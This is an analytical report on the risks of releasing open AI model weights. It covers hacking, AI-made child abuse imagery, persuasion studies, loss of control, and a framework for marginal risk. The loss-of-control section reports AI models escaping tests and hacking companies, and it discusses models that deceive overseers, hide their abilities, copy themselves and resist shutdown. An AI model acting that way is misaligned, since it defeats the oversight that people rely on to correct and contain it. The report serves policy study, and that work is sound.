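Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. The company needed a model that could read a log, and GLM-5.2, which was months behind the frontier, could. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Vetted access is another remedy, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders afterwards. But a victim can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack, and a small hospital may never apply. An organisation that has already downloaded a model avoids both problems.

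The weights of the models that attacked Hugging Face were not public, so a ban on open models would not have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI had deliberately made those models roughly equivalent to an open model with its safeguards removed. If open models remain six to seven months behind, then by early 2027 anyone will be able to download a model comparable to the best public ones of July 2026. Uren expects open models to be capable of such an attack soon.

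Some security experts and open-source developers who criticised the Mythos decision told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender could use the model, not only Anthropic's chosen partners. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab objected to relying on the judgement of a few private companies that don't answer to the public. Anthropic's later access levels met part of this criticism, but the company still decides who qualifies.

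### Whether withholding is still worthwhile

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and larger. Uren took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer expected to confine such abilities to well-meaning users. Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen their own systems and those of companies instead.

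Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* agrees that restricting Mythos is only a temporary measure, because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation. The United States threatened sanctions over distillation after Kimi K3. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through a supplier.

But Anthropic set out to buy time. A flaw that a software company repairs during the delay stays repaired, so a six-month head start can have permanent value even if every attacker has an equivalent model in the seventh month. Uren's argument is strongest against withholding a model that is no better at hacking than those already available, and much weaker against withholding the first open model to reach a new level, because publishing that model ends the head start. The most important decision therefore probably belongs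 to whichever open developer is ahead, which in 2026 has meant Z.ai or Moonshot rather than an American company.

### How cyber differs from biology

Developers can't recall released weights, whether the model helps with hacking or with pathogens. Damage from a cyberattack is often easier to undo than damage from a pathogen, since a company can change its passwords and restore its files, but not always. In July 2026 a hacker wiped Romania's land registry and its backups after a failed extortion attempt, and the property market was still at a standstill a week later. Nobody has linked that attack to AI. Stolen secrets also can't be made secret again, and an attack on a hospital can kill patients.

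Defenders gain more directly from AI in cyber than in biology. A model that finds a software flaw can help write the patch, and the software's maker can then send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. For this reason, Just Security calls the defenders-first release "uniquely effective" for cyber and expects other risks may need different treatment. Early access to a model with equivalent biological skills might help vaccine researchers, but vaccines would still be slow to test and manufacture.

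In cyber defence, the delay comes at a different point, when organisations install patches. This has often taken them weeks or months, while an AI system may exploit a new flaw within minutes or hours. A published patch can help attackers, because it reveals the flaw. ExploitBench tests for this danger by giving the model the patch. Kimi K3 did not take full control of any of the 41 targets, which is mildly reassuring about the open models of that summer. The volume of repairs is also growing. Uren noted that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days that July, many of them probably found with AI. Schools, hospitals and utilities often run old equipment for which no patch exists.

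These differences affect how long a developer should wait. A delay of several months could give the makers of major software time to fix many of the worst flaws, and Anthropic's staged access to Mythos follows that logic. The same delay would do little to protect against a pandemic or to help a water plant that has to replace its control system.

Cyber offence may still match biology in total cost, even if its worst case is less severe. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. If AI increased that by a fifth, the extra $100 billion would equal Righetti's estimate of the yearly harm from AI-assisted epidemics. Nobody has shown an increase of that size, and Righetti's figure is just as hypothetical. However, the cyber losses would come from thousands of separate thefts and shutdowns, few of which would meet a legal threshold of $1 billion for a single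 incident.

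## The case for documented abuse: sexual imagery made with open image models

For several years people have been using open image models to make sexual pictures of real women and children. By contrast, nobody is known to have started an epidemic with the help of an open model, and investigators often can't tell which model a hacker used. Those who give the sexual imagery the most weight argue that it should count for more than catastrophes that have not happened, because it has identifiable victims now and published weights contributed to it directly.

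Few of the documents that treat abuse imagery as a grave harm conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. The documents mostly recommend cleaner training data, stricter hosting sites, bans on specialised tools and quicker removal of the images.

### From hobbyist pornography to abuse images

An image generator learns from captioned pictures and can combine things it learned separately. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation with legal permission to view and assess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), says in *Harm without limits* (2026) that a model that recognises both children and sexual activity can produce CSAM unless safeguards stop it. Users can switch such safeguards off when a model's weights are open.

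Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, call the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 a "step-change", because people without technical skill could now misuse them. According to *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report written with the child-safety non-profit Thorn, enthusiasts improved open models until they produced realistic adult pornography, and other people then used the same models and techniques to make CSAM. Thiel and colleagues expected pictures indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon. By 2026 IWF analysts could often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they knew the child and that the scene had never taken place.

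In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B, a public index of about 5.8 billion online images, contained known child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the index to train Stable Diffusion, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Most American researchers may not legally look at such material, so they use software that compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected images, of which Thiel's team and its partners confirmed over 1,000. The true number was probably higher, because this method finds only images that somebody has already catalogued.

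LAION, the non-profit that published the index, took it offline. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group thought the abuse images had probably made the models better at producing harmful pictures. That is plausible but hard to establish, because only about one in 1.8 million images was suspected abuse, and a model can combine innocent pictures of children with adult pornography. A developer who removed every illegal picture from the training data might still publish a model that can make new ones.

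Filtering out adult material as well would probably do more, but it can't undo an earlier release. Thiel found that many users disliked the later, more heavily filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. They stayed with version 1.5, which remained the most popular model for explicit images.

### What the counts show

The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Its combined total for 2024 and 2025 was 15,036, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, while still images fell by about a third, to 4,586.

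In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The comparison slightly exaggerates the growth, since 2025 was a low year for still images and the half-year figure is below the total for 2024. If the same pace continued, though, the full-year total for 2026 would easily pass both.

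These figures count only what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found. They depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and they leave out whatever offenders keep offline or share through encrypted networks. AI also accounts for a small part of the problem, making up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF acted on in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

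In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

Other images show children who do not exist. The IWF considers these harmful too, because viewing them may strengthen a sexual interest in children, but the argument from identifiable victims applies less well to them. That argument is strongest for a woman the organisation calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. A man she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight and photographed the abuse. Offenders have since trained image models on those photographs and given the models away.

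For sexual imagery of adults, the best data are on the tools used to make it, not the images themselves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) analysed the descriptions of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share them. It found almost 35,000 model variants built to depict a particular real person, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of these variants, and they ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions signalled an intent to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

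Most people make these variants by low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. It can take as few as 20 pictures of the person and 15 minutes on a home computer. Download counts don't show how many abusive pictures people made, because one user may make thousands and another none. But they show large-scale demand, and they are consistent with the finding of Kapoor and colleagues that open models add considerably to the risk of NCII.

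### How much of it comes from open models

All of the variants that Hawkins counted depend on open weights, mainly those of Stable Diffusion and a newer model called Flux, because each variant is a small file that is useless without the model it modifies. Nobody appears to have published what share of the pictures and videos were made with open models. A picture or video file sometimes includes a record of the software that made it, but offenders can delete that record.

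No percentage is available, but the Internet Watch Foundation, which monitors offenders, calls open models "the tool of choice" for making AI-generated CSAM because they run privately and accept any request. Some dark web forums ban members who try to use hosted generators, since the company might keep records that identify them. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 specialised models on a single forum, some of them trained to reproduce known victims. This is good evidence about committed offenders who worry about the police, but it is little evidence about teenagers who fake pictures of classmates and have never visited such a forum.

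The rise in videos from 13 to 3,443 is the most direct sign that a new open release can change what offenders do. Developers published several open video models in 2025, and the IWF's analysts saw offenders start using them at once. The IWF says only that these models may have contributed to the increase. That caution is reasonable because its analysts may also have looked in different places, but a change in searching alone can't easily explain such a large rise.

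### Abuse by a closed system

The scandal that led the European Union to act in 2026 involved an image generator whose weights were not public. Early that year, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the EU's later ban as "direct fallout" from the episode.

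A closed model with poor safeguards can evidently do great harm, and it can reach people who would never install software themselves. The same is true of "nudifying" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators connected 11 boys with making or sharing the pictures. These apps may run open models behind their own interfaces, which makes it hard to divide the harm between open and closed systems.

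The marginal risk of open weights excludes images that people would otherwise have made with Grok or a similar hosted service. Open weights may add very little for a person who wants one fake nude of a colleague. They add much more for an offender who wants an unlimited, unmonitored supply of images of a particular child, because the operator of a hosted service could detect the requests and the photographs used for fine-tuning. The remedies also differ, since xAI can still change what Grok will generate, and regulators have an identifiable company to fine if it doesn't.

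### Why few people ask developers to withhold the weights

It is too late to withhold the models that offenders rely on for still images, because they are already public. They are also small. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, noted in 2024 that people could easily make realistic explicit images on consumer-grade hardware. The cost of computing is therefore no barrier, though it is a partial one for the largest language models. In its 2024 inquiry into open weights, the US government noted that the models behind such imagery tend to be smaller than those it was considering.

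Campaigners have therefore concentrated on other points at which somebody can intervene. Each of these measures leaves a gap.

| Where to act | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove abuse images, or all sexual content | Older models stay in use, and fine-tuning can put the content back |
| Hosting sites | Delete variants made to depict real people or abuse | The files are small and people can pass them on privately |
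| Specialised tools | Make it a crime to build, keep or supply them | Police have to find files that never go online |
| Distribution | Make platforms remove reported images quickly | Copies survive elsewhere |

Action by hosting sites looks the most promising for adult victims. Civitai hosted most of the variants that Hawkins found, so stricter rules there could keep casual users from getting thousands of them.

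The IWF's demands come closer to restricting release than they may appear to. Its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, wants technology companies to build tools that "cannot be abused this way". In a poll the IWF published with its March 2026 report, 82% of British adults wanted the government to make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design (Internet Watch Foundation, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, 2026). A company can largely meet that standard with a hosted generator, but no developer knows how to meet it with an open one, because users can retrain the model. Taken literally, the demand would rule out publishing any capable image model, although the IWF accepts that open models support legitimate research.

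### Laws aimed at tools and images

The British Parliament targeted specialised tools. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child abuse images, or to possess or supply one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. An internet company that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

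The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, such as whoever made the models of 128 named victims that the IWF found linked from one web page. A company may therefore publish a general image model in Britain, but an offender who fine-tunes it on abuse images will commit a crime merely by keeping the result. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but in late August its official text still marked section 72 as not in force.

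Since 6 February 2026, British law has also made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to ask someone else to create one (*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*). The Crime and Policing Act bans nudifying apps and requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

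The EU's rules could reach further. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to forbid anyone to put on the market an AI system intended to produce CSAM, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also forbids a system that was not intended for this if three conditions hold:

- Such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result of the way the system works.
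- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It is not a blanket ban on image generators, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse material.

The law's effect on open weights will depend largely on how courts and regulators understand "significant technical modification". Switching off a filter that comes with a downloaded model takes little skill. If that doesn't count as significant, a developer may have to keep the ability out of the weights or not publish them in the EU. If it does count, the developer is responsible only for what the model does as supplied, and offenders can carry on as before. Of all these laws, this one is the most likely to make a developer hesitate to release a general image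 model.

American law is narrower. The IWF noted in March 2026 that no federal statute explicitly criminalises image generators made for child abuse, though prosecutors can charge people who produce the images. A federal district court had recently held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material.

### Present victims and possible ones

Someone who prioritizes catastrophic risks can accept all of this evidence and still rank biological risks higher. The lives of people who might die in an epidemic matter as much as Olivia's, even though nobody can name those people before it happens. A rule that only demonstrated harms count would also make it impossible to prevent any disaster that gives no warning.

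Another, more practical reply is that a decision about release concerns the next model. If offenders can already make any still image they like, withholding another image generator will spare few victims, but withholding the first language model that could guide someone through making a virus might prevent an attack.

Critics answer that this reasoning discounts people who are suffering now. Righetti's figure for epidemic deaths rests on a chain of estimates, whereas the abuse is certain. Severity thresholds in American law exclude victims of this abuse, however many there are. The neglect mostly affects girls, who appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images in which the IWF recorded the child's sex in 2025. The harm also continues after the picture is made. In a 2017 Canadian survey of survivors, conducted before AI could make such images, nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by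 someone who had seen the pictures.

The total harm from this abuse isn't obviously smaller than the expected harm from biology, either. If preventing one person's abuse were worth $100,000, preventing the abuse of a million people a year would be worth $100 billion, the value Righetti put on the extra epidemic deaths. The $100,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable count of victims, but people who rank biology far ahead on expected harm need figures like these and have not supplied them.

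The critics are right that severity thresholds leave this harm out for reasons unrelated to how bad it is, but that does not make withholding weights the right response. The practical objection to withholding, that the models are already public, is hard to answer for still images but fails for models that can do something new. The video models of 2025 gave offenders an ability they had hardly used before, and a developer who had tested them for abuse could have delayed their release or removed sexual content from their training data. Under the Crime and Policing Act, ministers can authorise outside organisations to run such tests in Britain, but no developer has to submit a model for testing before publishing it.

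## Persuasion and loss of control: risks often listed and seldom decisive

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 for nine months, partly because it feared people would use the model to generate falsehoods. Since 2023 no major developer appears to have withheld a model's weights for that reason, or because the model might escape human control. Both dangers still appear on many lists of risks from open weights. Persuasion became less important in the debate even as laboratory evidence for it grew. Loss of control has become an established concern in AI policy, but not mainly as an argument about weights.

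### Why disinformation lost its place

Anthropic's policy framework prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. It leaves out persuasion, and so does the list of safety tests Amodei proposed in July 2026. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

Persuasion is seldom the decisive risk, partly because the expected surge in fake text had not visibly happened by 2023, when people urging caution began to choose which risks to focus on by the number of possible deaths. A lie about an election kills nobody directly and destroys no property, so it would rarely meet the severity thresholds in American law.

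Persuasion is also hard to forbid, because much of it is legitimate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A test that measures only how far opinions move doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer that capped its model's persuasiveness would hinder charities as well as propagandists, and politicians would dispute where it set the cap. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Any rule against persuasive AI would therefore have seemed aimed at Republicans.

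### How well AI persuades

The strongest evidence of how persuasive AI can be in conversation comes from Britain's AISI and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

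AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI beat the debaters even though they chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
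| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed seems to explain most of AI's advantage. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

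The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they no longer detected an effect from the human persuaders. They also detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

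Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a long conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

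Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

Kalla had also co-written *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. The two results are compatible if AI is very good at persuading people who are already listening but no better than anyone else at getting their attention. A shift of one point could still decide a close referendum, and the covert experiment covered only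 one policy.

The midterms fit this explanation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns were using AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign, according to Tadepalli, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those kept texting for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would have long conversations with 170 to 340 of them. Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, although Republicans had bought most of the AI advertising. That is weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and it concerns advertisements rather than conversations.

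### Little of the danger depends on open weights

All the persuasive models in the AISI and Oxford experiments were closed. Anyone who wants to use AI to persuade people can therefore pay for access to a hosted model, so publishing weights adds to the risk only where hosted models refuse to help.

AI models sometimes refuse to help people lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Several leading models, when told to argue for the theory and allowed to lie, substantially increased belief in it. But GPT-5.2 refused almost every time, and an instruction to give only accurate information made the false case much less convincing. Someone running an open model can train away the refusal and leave out the instruction. The marginal risk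 of releasing weights is therefore probably greatest for deliberate deception and small for ordinary campaigning. The deception was partly reversible, since later corrections undid its effect on belief.

Withholding only the most powerful models would do little to prevent AI persuasion, because small models can be persuasive too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. One was an open version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. The researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat that of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made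 them less accurate.

The second model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that a propagandist could do all this offline. An open model could probably do the choosing too, though perhaps less effectively.

Covert persuasion of the kind Velez and colleagues tested requires control of a chatbot that people already use. Open weights make a chatbot cheaper to build, but the builder still has to attract users. Companies with popular hosted services are best placed to slant millions of conversations, and they can't slant those of a person who runs an open model at home.

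### A model that nobody can switch off

If a published model began to deceive the people who oversee it, nobody could shut down every copy. Anyone with a copy could also remove its restraints, connect it to tools that let it act in the world, and instruct it to keep itself running. Most technical research on controlling AI assumes the operator wants to stay in control, but among thousands of people who download a model, some will take no precautions.

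*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against publishing the most capable models because developers lose control over the copies, but it leaves room for open release of weaker ones. Its concern is mostly with what other people do with those copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, goes further and considers AI that acts without any human directing it.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models fill about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. A government that found every large data centre in the world might still miss most of the places where a published model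 could run.

Future models may be able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when someone tries to shut them down. If such a model could also cause catastrophic harm, Barnett thinks stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but Barnett warns that even these measures might fail.

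However, companies can lose control of models they have never published. In the clearest incident so far, in July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people saw this as a "warning shot". OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya. In August, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

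Barnett's ratings also weaken the case for singling out open weights. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse, but gives training one the same rating, because a developer can't prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy. On this view, the safest course is not to train such a model, and keeping it closed is a poor substitute.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) argues that closed models would probably become dangerous first, because they have stayed about six months ahead of open ones. If companies had their own models under control by then, they could warn the public and prepare defences in the months before open models reached the same level, and they would still have the stronger AI afterwards.

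That argument depends on companies noticing the danger and announcing it promptly, which the ten-day delay makes less certain. It also depends on companies having trustworthy models to defend with, but according to the post, nobody yet knows how to align AI. Six months is a short time to negotiate international rules. A model may also become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to train it and equip it with tools. Barnett allows for this by counting a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could make it so by modifying it.

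International experts have mostly treated open weights as a misuse risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* discusses them as a problem of malicious users. It covers loss of control under a separate heading, along with companies' automation of their own AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also links removable safeguards to malicious use, and adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

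### Whether openness makes AI safer

Some people who fear AI takeover, such as Ryan Greenblatt, think releasing weights openly reduces that danger on balance, because it helps outside safety researchers and raises public awareness. For example, DeepSeek's release of R1 gave those researchers a model close to the leading ones to examine and retrain.

Amodei rejects the industry letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and Anthropic said in its statement that the opposite is at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. Publishing weights would help much less with developing safeguards if companies gave independent researchers full access to closed models. Open weights also help people who want to make AI more powerful, and some of their discoveries could bring the danger sooner.

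The argument from public awareness is less convincing, since anyone can see what AI can do by using a hosted chatbot. But releasing a model's weights lets outsiders test it without the developer's permission, and the developer can't quietly change it during testing.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects to restriction more broadly, arguing that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This is a good argument about models that already circulate, because people would keep trading copies in private. It is less persuasive about an unpublished model, which can circulate only if somebody steals or leaks it.

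### Why fear of takeover has not closed a major model

Loss-of-control risk is hard to test for before release. A developer can grade a model's answers to virology questions, but a model that can deceive its overseers might also hide its abilities during testing. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophic AI development by itself, and that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. Barnett sees this uncertainty as a reason to act early, but a company with a finished model and competitors close behind can treat it as a reason to publish.

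The people who worry most about takeover have also put little effort into restricting weights. Astral Codex Ten describes most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral. It recommends campaigning in advance only against dangers where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. Takeover is one of these, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. The post argues that hacking and bioterrorism probably aren't, since governments would restrict open models after the first serious attack, though it concedes that progress might be too fast for a small biological attack to come before a large one. It treats takeover as mainly a problem of the leading closed models, and so argues that there is no urgent reason to fight the many supporters of open weights.

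Few documents from 2025 or 2026 put persuasion or loss of control first when discussing model weights. On persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion* comes closest. It warns that small open models could help people run fake accounts or stir up unrest abroad, but it studies what makes AI persuasive and does not propose a policy on releases. On loss of control, *The Closing Window* is the clearest example. It recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and beginning talks with China, none of which would require a government to forbid anyone from publishing a model.

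## The case that no category yet has the evidence to justify restriction

Arguments differ over whether biology, hacking, abuse imagery or persuasion should determine a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. Some researchers and companies reply that nobody has shown, for any of these dangers, that withholding the weights is the right response. Kapoor and colleagues made the most careful version of this argument in a February 2024 position paper. They argued that existing research was not enough to establish how much risk open models add for most kinds of misuse, though they did not claim that the models are safe. They also argued that governments should not put heavy duties on open developers without a strong justification.

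### A six-step test

Kapoor and colleagues took their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before they decide what to protect. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse images.
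4. Show what open models add, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

An open model may write a flawless phishing email that seems to come from the victim's bank. If mail filters would stop the message whoever wrote it, the model adds little risk. To complete step four, a researcher would have to show that more such messages get past the filters, which is much harder than showing that they are well written. The researcher also can't assume that a closed model would have refused to help, because its safeguards may fail.

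### Seven studies, one of them complete

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether it covered each step fully, partly or not at all. For biology they took the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues, for cyber the paper by Seger and colleagues, and for CSAM the Stanford and Thorn report by Thiel and colleagues.

| Misuse | Steps missing from the study | Evidence of marginal risk |
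|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence, uncertainty | None |
| Cyberattack | Existing risk, marginal risk, uncertainty | None |
| Personalised phishing | Existing defences, marginal risk, uncertainty | None |
| Disinformation | Existing defences, marginal risk | None |
| NCII | Existing defences, uncertainty | Partial |
| Voice-cloning scams | None, but it covered four only partly | Partial |
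| CSAM | None | Full |

The biology study was the weakest. It did not compare models with the internet, consider how someone might attempt bioterrorism without a model, or examine whether controls on raw materials and DNA synthesisers might stop an attacker. It proposed liability and insurance without evidence that either would work against a well-resourced attacker. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it.

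Only the CSAM report was complete. Thiel and colleagues measured a baseline, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied. They traced most of those images to Stable Diffusion, explained how its users disabled the watermark, and described the weaknesses of several possible defences.

Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. Their scores are also better evidence about the seven papers they assessed than about the dangers those papers address, because a single paper can't cover everything known about a subject. The controlled biology experiments by RAND and OpenAI, which would have filled part of the gap in the biology row, appear only in a footnote, without a score.

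### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues went through all six steps themselves for two threats, one of which was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Hackers and governments already did this with fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and with free toolkits such as Metasploit. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders respond by layering their protections, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and by paying outsiders to report bugs.

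Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws in software. Closed models offered little extra protection, because a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in the same short piece of vulnerable code. Defenders could use language models too, for example to extend fuzzing tools or explain what a suspicious file does. The paper therefore rated the marginal risk as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically.

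Their other case was NCII, where they found a considerable marginal risk. The harm was already large before open image models. People had long made fake nudes with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older face-swapping techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models could be fine-tuned on a particular person, which let someone with no skill make new pictures of that person far more easily than with Photoshop.

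Even so, Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend withholding image models. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading, because many run on a phone or laptop. They preferred action against variants made for abuse and against the distribution of the pictures. Their case against restriction is therefore based on missing evidence for biology and cyber. For sexual imagery the evidence exists, but they argue that restriction would come too late for models already in circulation.

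### What later evidence has overtaken

The low rating for vulnerability detection is out of date. It was based on models that could recognise a simple flaw in a few lines of code, but by April 2026 a closed model was finding thousands of serious flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that open models were only months behind on cyber tasks that summer. Nobody can now assume that the offence-defence balance will stay roughly where it was.

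The assumption that defenders would have better tools than attackers has held up better, but partly because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to defenders first. That makes the 2024 paper harder to cite as an argument against withholding.

It doesn't follow that the marginal risk is now high. According to a Semafor column, Kimi K3 is far behind the top models at finding vulnerabilities. Closed models' safeguards have not reliably stopped hackers. The reports of Chinese state-linked groups using DeepSeek concern routine work and malware, which Kapoor and colleagues treated as a separate threat from finding vulnerabilities. A fair rating today would be "uncertain and rising", and the risk would need to be reassessed after each large jump in capability.

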